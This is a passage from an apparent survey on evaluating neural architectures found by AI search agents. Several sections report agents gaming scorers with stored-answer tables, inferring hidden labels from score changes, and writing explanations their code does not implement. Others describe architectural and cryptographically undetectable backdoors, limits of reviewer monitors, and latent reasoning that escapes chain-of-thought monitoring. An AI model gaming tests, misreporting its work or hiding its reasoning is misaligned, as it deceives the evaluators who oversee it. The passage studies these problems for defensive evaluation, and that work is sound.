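Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two scores averaged between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy. Longer searches did not reliably reduce it. In one search, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search instead selected a table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the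 hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test scores a reward hacking gap, but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features that worked alone failed when combined. More demanding visible tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler. Whatever the cause of the gap, the hidden tests showed how much the visible score overstated the result.

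For an architecture, the private score should use a different method as well as different data. A future-token leak in the network will lower the loss on secret texts just as it does on public ones. Tests in which the model has to generate its own answers are better. They are still a finite sample, so a small gap between the public and private scores doesn't prove that the design is sound.

### Reviewing code before it spreads

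Another defence is to have a reviewer read each candidate's code before the search builds on it. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, gave this job to a second agent in their system, Vesper. They tested it on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps, with the largest possible sum of radii. After each program got its score, the reviewer decided whether it had exploited the scorer. Rejected programs could not become parents of new ones.

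The reviewer rejected 7.8% of the programs written by a stronger language model in one setup and 16.6% in another, but none of those written by a weaker model. Without a reviewer, the stronger model's top recorded score was over ten billion, while the best real solutions score near 2.636. The higher score is impossible because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88.

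After Ishibashi and colleagues removed all scores above 3 from the results of the unreviewed runs, review showed no benefit. The stronger model's best valid score was 2.636 in both set-ups without review, and 2.636 and 2.631 with review. But the comparison covered one task with two runs per set-up, and the false scores were easy to spot. Review should matter more when a false score looks plausible, such as a 5% improvement in loss.

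SpecBench seems to show the opposite effect of model strength, since its stronger models had smaller gaps. Both results may be right, because most of the SpecBench gap comes from weak programming, while exploiting a scorer takes some skill.

Vesper's results do not include the reviewer's error rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a separate test in which GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, detected only 63% of exploits. At that rate, the chance of catching all ten of ten independent exploits is about 1%, and a single missed exploit with a high score can dominate a search. Lange and colleagues built three reviewers to detect ordinary errors in GPU kernels. These reviewers were right 73–82% of the time on sets of 30 kernels where guessing would get half right.

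Review can also happen after the search. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applies it to Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, a reviewer examined the fastest kernel that had passed as correct. If the kernel exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, the reviewer moved on to the next-fastest. An evaluator can work down a ranking of architectures in the same way.

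### Rerunning the winner elsewhere

The strictest defence is to rebuild the result where the search has never had access:

1. Copy only the architecture's code to a clean machine, without the search's training script, saved weights or scoring code.
2. Run the causality and batch checks, with a planted leak to confirm that they work.
3. Train the architecture and the baseline with an independent script.
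4. Keep the test labels on another machine, which scores the final predictions and sends nothing back to the search.
5. For a classifier, also train a copy on shuffled labels. If it still beats chance on the real test, test information is reaching it.

This removes altered timers, stored answers and test files that the training script could read. If the claim includes the search's own training recipe, someone has to review the recipe's script line by line before using it in step 3. A rerun on the same data does not remove shortcuts in the data.

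*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows how persistent these shortcuts can be. Nine agents based on Claude looked for ways to train a strong language model using labels from a weaker one. The researchers had removed the true labels from the agents' machines and scored the predictions on a remote server. On maths problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need either model's judgement. They also deduced some test labels from changes in the returned score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very low, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

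Withholding the score from the search stops agents from deducing labels, but they can still use patterns in the data. Some of these shortcuts worked even on test data that Wen and colleagues had chosen to differ from the training data, so they recommend testing on entirely new datasets. When they moved two methods from chat data to maths and coding problems, the best one worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on coding problems.

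## What reading the architecture can establish

An architecture found by automated search is a graph or a program, so people can read the whole design before training it. Some properties follow from the design whatever the weights are, so they still hold after retraining and on inputs that no test included.

Reading an architecture can establish only the few properties that hold whatever the weights are. These can include which inputs can affect which outputs, how much computation and storage the network needs and, in some designs, how sharply the output can change as the input changes. They can't include accuracy or good behaviour, because almost any network gives the same output for every input when all its weights are zero.

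| Property | What to work out from the design | How to check the code |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Whether any output uses later tokens | Change the last token and compare earlier outputs, as in the leak test |
| Symmetry | Which changes to the input leave the output unchanged, or change it in the same way | Shift or reorder an input and compare |
| Cost per token | The number of operations, as a formula in the length of the text | Count operations and measure time at several lengths |
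| Memory growth | Everything the model keeps from one token to the next | Measure storage after 1,000 and 10,000 tokens |
| Receptive field | The part of the input that can reach a given output | Change something outside that part and look for any effect |
| Maximum serial depth | The longest chain of operations in which each needs the previous result | Find the longest path in the computation graph |
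| Bounded sensitivity | The most that each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs | Multiply the limits, then search for a pair of inputs that exceeds the product |

These checks work with random weights and take little time. A failure proves that the code lacks the property, but the checks cover only the inputs someone tried, so any guarantee that the property holds still depends on the argument from the layout.

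The receptive field can be calculated from the architecture. In a stack of eight convolutions that each take four neighbouring tokens as input, each output depends on at most $1 + 8 \times 3 = 25$ tokens. If positions have no other way to exchange information, training cannot let the network use a word 30 tokens back. Symmetry can be just as restrictive on what a network can learn. An attention layer with no mask and no information about position gives each word the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

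Serial depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it answers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in one pass, only problems that very shallow parallel circuits can solve. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) extended this result to Mamba and its relatives, which update a memory token by token, but with updates simple enough to compute in parallel. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot keep track of five objects through a long series of shuffles. A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, because each new token adds another round of computation.

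Ordinary layers have no bound on sensitivity, since training can make their weights arbitrarily large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved that standard attention has no such bound over unrestricted inputs either. Some designs enforce a bound by rescaling each layer's weights. The bounds multiply across layers, so if each of ten layers can enlarge a difference by at most a factor of 1.1, together they can enlarge it by at most a factor of 2.6. At a factor of 2 per layer, the combined bound is 1,024, which is too loose to be much use.

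### Reading one update rule

Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), the winner of the 16-agent search on linear attention, is short enough to analyse by hand. It divides its memory corrections by

$$\kappa = 1 + (1-\rho)\left(\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - 2k^{\top}\mu\right)$$

where $k$ is the current key, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ and $\rho$ are learned. If $\kappa$ came close to zero, a single token could wreck the memory. But the formulas that produce $\mu$ and $\rho$ keep the length of $\mu$ below 1/8 and $\rho$ between 0 and 1/8, so $\kappa$ always stays between about 0.76 and 1.27. No training run can break this.

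The same formulas show that the context vector gets little priority. Liu, An and colleagues explain that correcting this vector before the matrix gives shared context priority. But that first correction removes only a fraction $\rho\beta/\kappa$ of the error, where $\beta$ is the average of some gates and lies between 0 and 1. That fraction is always below 16%, and it begins at 0.4% if the gates start near one half. On any one token, this leaves at least 84% of the error to the matrix. The vector has no built-in decay, though, so its influence may still build up over a long text.

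The amount of computation each architecture needs is also easy to compare. By the paper's own count, CFDN needs 0.013% more operations per token in training than its parent, GDN2. One agent derives each candidate's count, another checks it, and an automated check compares the number of weights with the code. Liu, An and colleagues point out that neither this count nor a completed training run proves that a program computes what its specification describes.

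### What a fixed-size memory can hold

Suppose a linear-attention model keeps one memory matrix of 128 by 128 numbers at 16 bits each, or 262,144 bits in total. A random token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so the memory can hold at most about 15,400 random tokens, whatever the model's weights are.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a general version of this limit. Take a model whose memory has $|S|$ possible states, and ask it to repeat a random text of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$. Then

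$$P(\text{perfect copy}) \le \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

The proof is short. After the model has read the text and the instruction to copy it, its output depends only on which of $|S|$ possible states its memory is in. It can therefore produce at most $|S|$ different answers, and each answer is correct for only one of the $D^L$ possible texts.

In the example, 15,420 tokens need 262,140 bits and just fit in the memory. One more token raises this to 262,157 bits, 13 more than the memory holds, and the chance of a perfect copy falls to at most 1 in 8,192. For a text of 15,430 tokens, the chance is at most about 1 in $10^{50}$.

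Real text is more predictable than random tokens. If a model could predict a text well enough that each token carried only 3 bits of new information, the same memory might hold about 87,000 tokens of it. The limit also matters much less when the question comes before the text, because the model then only has to keep the answer. Transformers avoid the limit by storing something for every token, so their memory grows with the text.

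Models usually fail well before they run out of memory. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. A 300-letter string contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit in ninety 16-bit numbers. Mamba still needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers to learn to copy strings of this length. In another experiment, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters. In tests on longer strings, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' declined gradually.

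They also tested released language models on looking up a number in a phone book placed in the prompt. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, although the Mamba models had lower perplexity on general text. *Simple Linear Attention Language Models Balance the Recall-Throughput Tradeoff* (Arora et al., 2024) found more broadly that designs with larger memories recall more.

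CFDN's larger version shows the same gap between capacity and use. Each of its 18 layers has 16 matrices, which together hold about 75 million bits at 16 bits per number, enough for about 5 million random tokens from its vocabulary. Yet when it has to find one number in ordinary prose, it succeeds every time in texts of 2,000 tokens, 74% of the time at 4,000 and 21% at 8,000. It was trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, so the failures at 4,000 tokens occur within its training length and at about a thousandth of the theoretical limit.

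Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with the size of the model. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them. So reading a design can rule out an ability, but it can seldom confirm that a trained model will have one.

### Testing an explanation by removing a part

Reading the architecture also suggests explanations of why it works, such as "the gate stops old information from interfering". Researchers can test this explanation with an ablation, in which they remove the gate or replace it with something simpler, retrain the network and compare the results. They retrain because the other layers have adapted to the gate, so removing it from a trained network would hurt performance even if a network trained without it would perform just as well.

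If the gate adds 5% more weights, the network without it should have the same number of weights added elsewhere. Otherwise, the comparison also measures the effect of size. A better control keeps the size and compute the same and removes only the claimed mechanism, for instance by giving the gate a fixed value that ignores the input. Both versions should be trained with several random seeds.

Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search*, did this for searched cells in the DARTS space. They first scored every operation in 2,589 of the best known architectures:

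$$\text{importance} = \text{average accuracy of the neighbours} - \text{accuracy of the original}$$

The neighbours are all the cells that differ only in that operation, either in its type or in one of its connections. A score near zero means the choice hardly matters. The accuracies are predictions from the benchmark NAS-Bench-301, so the scores could reflect prediction errors.

To rule that out, they took 30 of the architectures, switched off operations one after another and retrained each version from scratch. Each architecture has 16 operations in its two cells. On average, accuracy didn't fall significantly until they had switched off the six least important. Losing the two most important operations did as much harm as losing nearly half of all the operations, starting with the least important. In another test, they replaced the cell that reduces image resolution with a copy of the other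 cell, and accuracy didn't change significantly. Most of the variety in the DARTS space comes from searching for the resolution-reducing cell separately, so most of that variety has little effect on accuracy.

Wan and colleagues found that only two convolutions and the plain copy mattered much among the seven operation types, and that the important parts resembled patterns familiar from human designs. When they required random cells to contain those patterns, nearly all of the cells matched or beat those found by the best published searches. This is stronger evidence than a list of common features, because they used the explanation to build new architectures and then tested them.

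*Interpretable Neural Architecture Search via Bayesian Optimisation with Weisfeiler-Lehman Kernels* (Ru et al., 2021) describes an earlier method that finds such patterns during the search. The method counts small recurring groups of connected operations, called motifs, in each architecture and learns to predict accuracy from the counts. The fitted model shows whether more of a given motif raises or lowers the predicted accuracy. Ru and colleagues used the helpful motifs to guide the design of new architectures. Each motif is still worth testing with an ablation, because it can be common in good networks without making them good.

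### Explanations written by agents

Agent-driven systems produce an explanation for every candidate. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoExplore, whose agents must write each idea as a hypothesis with a predicted effect, a mechanism and a result that would disprove it. Every hypothesis starts with a confidence of 0.5. A supporting result moves the confidence towards 1 by at most a fifth of the remaining distance, and a contradicting result moves it towards 0 by at most the same fraction.

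In one search on CIFAR-10, the system collected 117 hypotheses, of which 19 passed a confidence of 0.7 and three were refuted. Koo and colleagues report that hypotheses with higher confidence better predicted whether a change would raise accuracy. Those with confidence between 0.5 and 0.75 were right 65% of the time, and those above 0.75 were right in 24 of 30 cases. They compare these rates with a chance level of 50%, but by their own counts about 62% of all changes raised accuracy. An agent that always predicted an improvement would therefore do nearly as well as the hypotheses between 0.5 and 0.75. The group above 0.75 did better, but it is small.

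The best network reached 94.11% accuracy. The hypothesis behind it was that a few "global shape tokens", which collect a summary of the whole image and send it back to every position, would help the network recognise shapes as well as textures. Koo and colleagues list this hypothesis among their confirmed findings, although three results supported it and two went against it, for a confidence of 0.601.

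The code in the paper's appendix does something else. For each position in the image, it compares the features there with a few learned vectors and adds a transformed mixture of those vectors. It never combines features from different positions, so there is no summary of the image to send back. This is true for any weights. With the printed settings, the last stage has a single learned vector, and the module adds the same numbers to every position of every image. An ordinary bias term would do the same. (Those settings give about 0.67 million weights, against the 0.9 million in the paper's results, so the trained version may have had different ones.)

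Other parts of the agent's description are missing from the code, including simulated particles and separate frequency bands. The settings file sets the number of stored prototypes and how fast they change, but the model doesn't use these values. Apart from the module, the code builds a small residual network, a standard human design. The agent had presented its proposal as two small changes to a parent with about 57% accuracy. The increase to 94% probably came from the residual blocks.

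The ablations in Koo and colleagues' main results remove parts of the search system, such as its memory. Testing the module itself, with ten training runs that include it and ten that don't, would take at most ten hours on one GPU, because runs were limited to 30 minutes each.

HypoExplore has one agent write the idea and another write the code. Xu and colleagues call the mismatch that can result between idea and code "implementation drift", and in ASI-Arch a single agent writes both the motivation and the code to avoid it. This helps keep the two consistent but doesn't test the explanation. Another agent in ASI-Arch estimates the effect of each component by comparing similar architectures that differ in a few parts. Xu and colleagues describe this as an approximation to an ablation study that needs no extra runs. The approximation is poor in a search with noisy scores and one run per candidate,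 because the other differences between the architectures and the luck of each run also affect the comparison.

Their explanation of why the best designs work has a similar weakness. They had a language model read the written motivations of all 1,773 candidates and count the components mentioned. The motivations for the best designs mostly mention gates and convolutions. But the count covers only these descriptions, and the HypoExplore example shows how much a description can differ from its program.

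A transfer test by Xu and colleagues is more informative. The system turned patterns from the 105 winners into rules and applied them to three other model families at 340 million parameters. Average benchmark scores rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. The last two gains could be noise, especially since the system chose each variant from several candidates. The GLA gain is harder to explain as noise and suggests that the rules are useful, at least for close relatives of DeltaNet.

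In the CFDN search, the agents also had to state in advance which result would count against each proposal, and a separate agent checked that the code matched the specification. CFDN's predecessor corrected the matrix before the context vector, which improved language modelling but weakened common sense and retrieval. An agent reversed the order to produce CFDN. Since the two designs differ mainly in this order, comparing them comes close to a controlled test and supports the claim that order matters. But the comparison depends on single runs and on the retrieval proxy that later proved misleading.

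Zhao, Wu and colleagues treat a network's code, written rationale and measured behaviour as separate kinds of evidence, and note that the code may not implement the stated intention. They also test some of the discovered mechanisms by ablation, which is still uncommon for agent-designed networks. Until a mechanism has been tested this way, an evaluator should treat the agent's explanation of it as a hypothesis to test.

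### Triggers hidden in the layout

Reading can also turn up parts that someone added to do harm. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Most research concerns backdoors in the weights, which retraining from scratch on clean data would remove. Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, showed that a backdoor can also be in the architecture. They added ordinary-looking components that made an image classifier respond to a chosen pattern. The backdoor survived complete retraining because it didn't depend on any particular weights.

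Langford and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, extended the method to arbitrary triggers and described 12 types of architectural backdoor. In their tests of whether people could find these backdoors, machine-learning developers identified the suspicious components in only 37% of cases and preferred the model with the backdoor in 33%. Language models did better than the developers.

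Researchers built these backdoors deliberately. A search that rewards only accuracy does not specifically favor backdoors, but a compromised agent or malicious contributor could add one to a candidate. Retraining the winning architecture on a clean machine would not remove the backdoor, and ordinary test sets would not contain its trigger.

A reviewer has the best chance of finding a problem when the design is short and the questions are specific. These include whether any path carries the input around the trained layers to a point near the output, whether any component without weights lacks a clear purpose, and where the fixed numbers in the code come from. The reviewer can remove any part that raises a concern and retrain the network. It also helps to remove every part that doesn't improve performance, because Wan and colleagues' results suggest that cells found by search can contain several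 such parts, and an accuracy test wouldn't reveal what else those parts might do.

The strictest option is to have someone reimplement the architecture from its mathematical description, without copying the code. The new version will lack anything the description omits, so if it scores much worse than the original, the description has left out something that matters. In the HypoExplore case, this would have exposed the mismatch at once. Reimplementation doesn't help if the description also includes the harmful part and gives a plausible reason for it.

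### Long programs and routers

A DARTS cell fits on one page, and a reviewer can check each of its eight operations against a known list. An agent's program may have thousands of lines, with special cases for different hardware, text lengths or training stages. The reviewer has to read every case, including those that rarely run. The leaks that Kim and colleagues found in released models were in fallback code that many users never ran. Inspecting the graph of operations that the program executes helps, because the graph leaves out unused settings and dead code. But one recorded graph covers only the branches taken for one input, so the reviewer has to record several.

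Ablations also become harder as the number of parts grows. Eight parts can interact in 28 pairs, while 40 parts can interact in 780. Testing the removal of each of those 780 pairs with 16 seeds would take 12,480 training runs. Researchers can test only a few of the pairs, so explanations of large designs will remain partly untested.

The code of a network with routers shows which routes a token could take, but even careful reading can't show which ones the network will use, because that depends on the learned weights. A router selects which of several paths to use for each token. If a 24-layer network chose one of four paths in each layer, a token could take $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, different routes. Many routers instead blend all the paths in varying proportions, in which case even a list of routes isn't informative.

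ASI-Arch's five finalists all combine several paths through learned gates or routers, and they process prompts at 52–59% of DeltaNet's speed. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a simpler version that keeps most of the gain, and a search could favor such versions by subtracting a small penalty from the score for each added component. In the DARTS space, at least, Wan and colleagues found that much simpler rules performed just as well.

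## What inspecting the trained network adds

Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, which compute $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, -x)$. Its output is

$$y = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

With both weights at 1, the network computes the absolute value of $x$. With weights of 1 and −1 it returns $x$ itself, and with both at 0 it returns zero for every input. The three trained networks share one architecture, so a reviewer can't tell from the layout alone which one will be used.

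The larger version of Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN) also holds nearly everything it has learned in its 1.3 billion weights, which take up about 2.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

An evaluator who has the weights can answer some questions that the design leaves open. If the network has routers, the evaluator can run a large sample of text through it and record which path each token takes. This may show that the network hardly uses some paths. In CFDN, the evaluator can use the trained gates to find the actual share of each error that the context vector corrects, whereas the formulas give only an upper limit. These measurements describe one trained network, so they must be repeated on several retrained copies to support a claim about the architecture.

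### Three levels of access

What an evaluator can learn depends on what the developer provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (outputs only), white-box access (weights and everything the network computes internally) and outside-the-box access (training data, code, documentation and internal test results).

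| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run test sets and try hostile inputs | How well the network does on average on similar data, and that any failure found is real |
| Weights as well | Use gradients to look for failures, examine internal values, train the network further | Which parts cause a failure, and which hidden abilities a little more training brings out |
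| Training data and history as well | Search the data, rerun the training, read earlier results | Whether test data leaked into training, and where a fault came from |

For a searched architecture, the history should include the search log, which the evaluator needs to correct the winner's score for selection.

Much of the case for fuller access concerns rare failures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. An evaluator with the weights can use one backward pass through the network to find the direction in which to change all of them to increase the error. An evaluator who sees only outputs can estimate the same direction by changing one number at a time, which takes about 3,072 queries per step. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones. Other black-box attacks depend on finding an attack on an open model and trying it on the closed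 one, which may work less well if the closed model has an unfamiliar architecture.

Access to the weights also lets evaluators test what a model can do after further training. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but in studies cited by Casper and colleagues, researchers undid this training almost entirely with a small number of harmful examples. A model that refuses all harmful requests in a black-box test may therefore still be able to fulfil them, and anyone who later gets the weights can train it to do so.

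Casper and colleagues also describe a language model that might flatter its users' political views. Black-box tests can show only that it didn't do so in the conversations tested. An evaluator with access to the model's internal values can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can detect this, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This inference can fail, though, because the model may store the information in a form that the probe can't detect.

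Casper and colleagues acknowledge that fuller access has limits. Gradients are less useful for attacking language models than image models, because text consists of separate tokens that can't change by small amounts. Some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as white-box ones, and the two find different failures. Methods for interpreting internal values are imperfect, and researchers have thoroughly explained only how networks perform simple tasks. Fuller access also makes leaks of the model more likely. To reduce that risk, they suggest letting auditors run their programs on the developer's servers or work in a secure room on its premises.

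*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. This access provides evidence about the actual system, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and works the same way regardless of the model's internals. The last advantage is especially important for new architectures, because an evaluator can run the same question-answering test on a transformer and on a design that an agent invented last week, while many white-box tools would need adapting first.

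### Proving a property for a whole set of inputs

The most rigorous use of the weights is formal verification, which tries to prove that a network meets a specification for every input in a set. The basic method starts with limits on the input and uses them to calculate limits on the output of each layer in turn.

In the two-neuron network with both weights at 1, suppose that $x$ can be any number from −1 to 1, and the specification requires $y$ to be at most 1.5. The simplest calculation treats each neuron separately. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The property is true, but this range is too wide to prove it, because the calculation includes the case where $a$ and $b$ are both 1, which no input can cause.

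A better calculation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Over this range,

$$a \le \frac{1 + x}{2}, \qquad b \le \frac{1 - x}{2}$$

Adding the two gives $y \le 1$, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs. In larger networks, straight-line limits like these usually leave a gap between the limit they prove and the output's true maximum. The program can then split the problem into cases. In this example, if $x$ is positive, $b$ is zero and $y$ equals $x$. If $x$ is negative, $a$ is zero and $y$ equals $-x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1.

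Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that splitting one ReLU produces two smaller problems, one where it outputs 0 and one where it outputs $x$. With $n$ undecided ReLUs, there can be $2^n$ cases. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but every known method guaranteed to find one or rule one out can take exponential time in the worst case. The proof encodes any puzzle from a standard family of hard logic puzzles as a ReLU network, so that some input violates the specification exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

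The worst case is often avoidable. Katz and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on a prototype system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each of its networks has 300 ReLUs, which allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Reluplex delays splitting ReLUs into cases for as long as possible, and many never need to be split. If the input set is so small that all but ten of the 300 ReLUs stay in one state, only 1,024 cases remain. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a proof will be, since a narrow property of a large network may be easier to prove than a broad property of a small one.

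### What the current tools can handle

An annual competition compares these programs on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, for which eleven teams submitted tools. Tools earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The time limits for all the problems in one benchmark could total at most six hours.

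The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line limits with case splitting and runs on a graphics processor. Its developers say it supports convolutions, pooling, connections that skip layers, recurrent networks, transformers, and nonlinear functions such as ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. One benchmark in the competition uses VGG-16, an image network from 2014 with 138 million weights, and another uses vision transformers. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem in these benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, despite years of work.

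A completed proof may also not hold for the network as it runs, because most tools reason about exact numbers, while a processor rounds every result. In earlier rounds the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a specification only within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would be right under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample had to break the specification with no tolerance, on a fixed software version, before it could count against another tool's proof. An evaluator should therefore be wary of a proof that holds by a margin as small as the rounding error.

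A more basic problem is that a verification tool needs a valid way to bound every operation in the network, and an agent searching for architectures by writing code can invent an operation that the tool can't bound. The competition also requires networks in ONNX, a standard file format. If an agent has written its own GPU kernel, someone must first express the same calculation in standard operations. The proof then covers only the rewritten version, so the evaluator has to test separately that the kernel gives the same results.

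A few lines of mathematics can sometimes supply the missing bound. CFDN divides its memory corrections by $\kappa$, which depends on the product $k^{\top}\mu$ of two vectors with 128 coordinates each. A program that bounds every coordinate separately would allow this product to reach 16, so it couldn't rule out division by zero. An evaluator could add by hand the tighter limit on the product that follows from the vectors' lengths, which keeps $\kappa$ above about 0.76.

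Properties are harder to prove for long texts because a linear-attention model updates its memory at every token, and the uncertainty in the calculated limits can grow with each update. If it grew by 1% per token, it would be over 400 million times larger after 2,000 tokens, and the limits might be useless even if the model itself were stable. When a tool can't finish or doesn't support an operation, the property remains unproved, and the evaluator has to rely on tests or prove a narrower property, such as a limit on one layer.

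### Interpretability tools built for transformers

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms that people understand. Many of its methods depend on the parts a network has. In a transformer, for example, each attention layer calculates how much weight every token gives to each earlier one, and researchers often begin by looking at these weights. Linear attention never calculates them separately, but in its simplest form they can be recovered exactly. The memory is a sum of earlier writes, so its output is

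$$S_t q_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \, (k_i^{\top} q_t)$$

and the number in brackets is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $i$. In DeltaNet, each new write also alters what remains of the earlier ones. An analyst can still recover the weights, but has to multiply out every update in between. CFDN's second memory adds more terms.

Other methods need much less. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of them on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models. The first changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal values. The second reads off the prediction the model would make if it stopped at an earlier layer. The third looks for the correct answer inside models trained to give wrong ones under certain conditions. Most of them worked, and some worked better when they also used the model's recurrent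 memory.

This is encouraging for searches that stay close to known language models. Mamba, RWKV and transformers all pass a vector for each token from layer to layer, and each layer adds its result to that vector. The three methods work on these vectors and hardly depend on how a layer computes its result. They will probably still work if a search changes only the inside of the layers, but a design that connects the layers differently could require new methods.

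Detailed explanations transfer less easily between architectures. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how a Mamba model identifies which of two people receives something in a sentence. They found that a short convolution in one layer moved information about each name one position forward. Someone looking for attention weights would have missed this step. Tracing a behaviour through the gated paths of ASI-Arch's finalists would probably take even longer.

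### Networks that are easier to read

Some researchers make the network itself easier to understand, instead of improving the tools. Gao and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, they removed parts of the network until only those needed for the task remained. They call these remaining parts a circuit, and the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar training loss.

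When they instead disabled only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell severely. The circuit was therefore necessary for the task as well as sufficient. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of what each part does.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked for explanations of single weights. It compared sparse models trained on code and on simple stories with two ordinary models, including Pythia-70m, a small public language model. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. The figure for non-zero weights is the important one because weights of zero need no explanation, so most weights in a network made almost entirely of zeros are trivially easy to explain.

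The results so far come from small models and simple behaviours, and sparse networks run inefficiently on graphics processors, which are fastest on dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues are trying to apply the method to existing models. They train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with simple conversions between the two at each layer, so that a circuit in the sparse network can help explain the ordinary one. An architecture search that rewards only loss and speed gives no credit for readability, but a search could also reward sparse or otherwise readable designs directly.

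### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a monitor can read these steps for signs of a mistake or a harmful plan. An architecture can also repeat its internal computation without writing anything. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to feed its last internal vector back in as the next input, instead of first choosing a word.

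One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits, nearly 2,000 times as much, and its contents need not correspond to words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warns that designs of this kind could remove a useful safety check, and asks developers to consider this when choosing an architecture.

Written reasoning is an imperfect record, however. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues slipped hints into test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Hidden reasoning, for its part, can be partly inspected. Hao and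 colleagues decoded some of their model's vectors and found that one vector could represent several possible next steps at once. But they did this on small logical problems where they knew what the steps should be.

A search that rewards accuracy per unit of computation may well favour hidden loops, because writing a token at every step takes time. The layout shows whether such a loop exists and how many steps it allows. If a design has one, the evaluator can train a version that must write out its steps and measure how much accuracy the developer would lose by requiring readable reasoning.

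### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Inspection also has a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes two ways a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger in a classifier.

The first method works for any model and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that looks for a valid signature in tiny details of the input and changes the model's answer when it finds one. An evaluator without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so no feasible number of black-box tests will reveal the backdoor. Someone who examined the network itself might notice the extra component.

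The second method defeats that examination too, but only for certain simple networks. Their first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the later layers. The trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly altered distribution that contains a secret pattern, and leaves everything else, including the data and the training procedure, as prescribed. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with the architecture, the weights and the training data.

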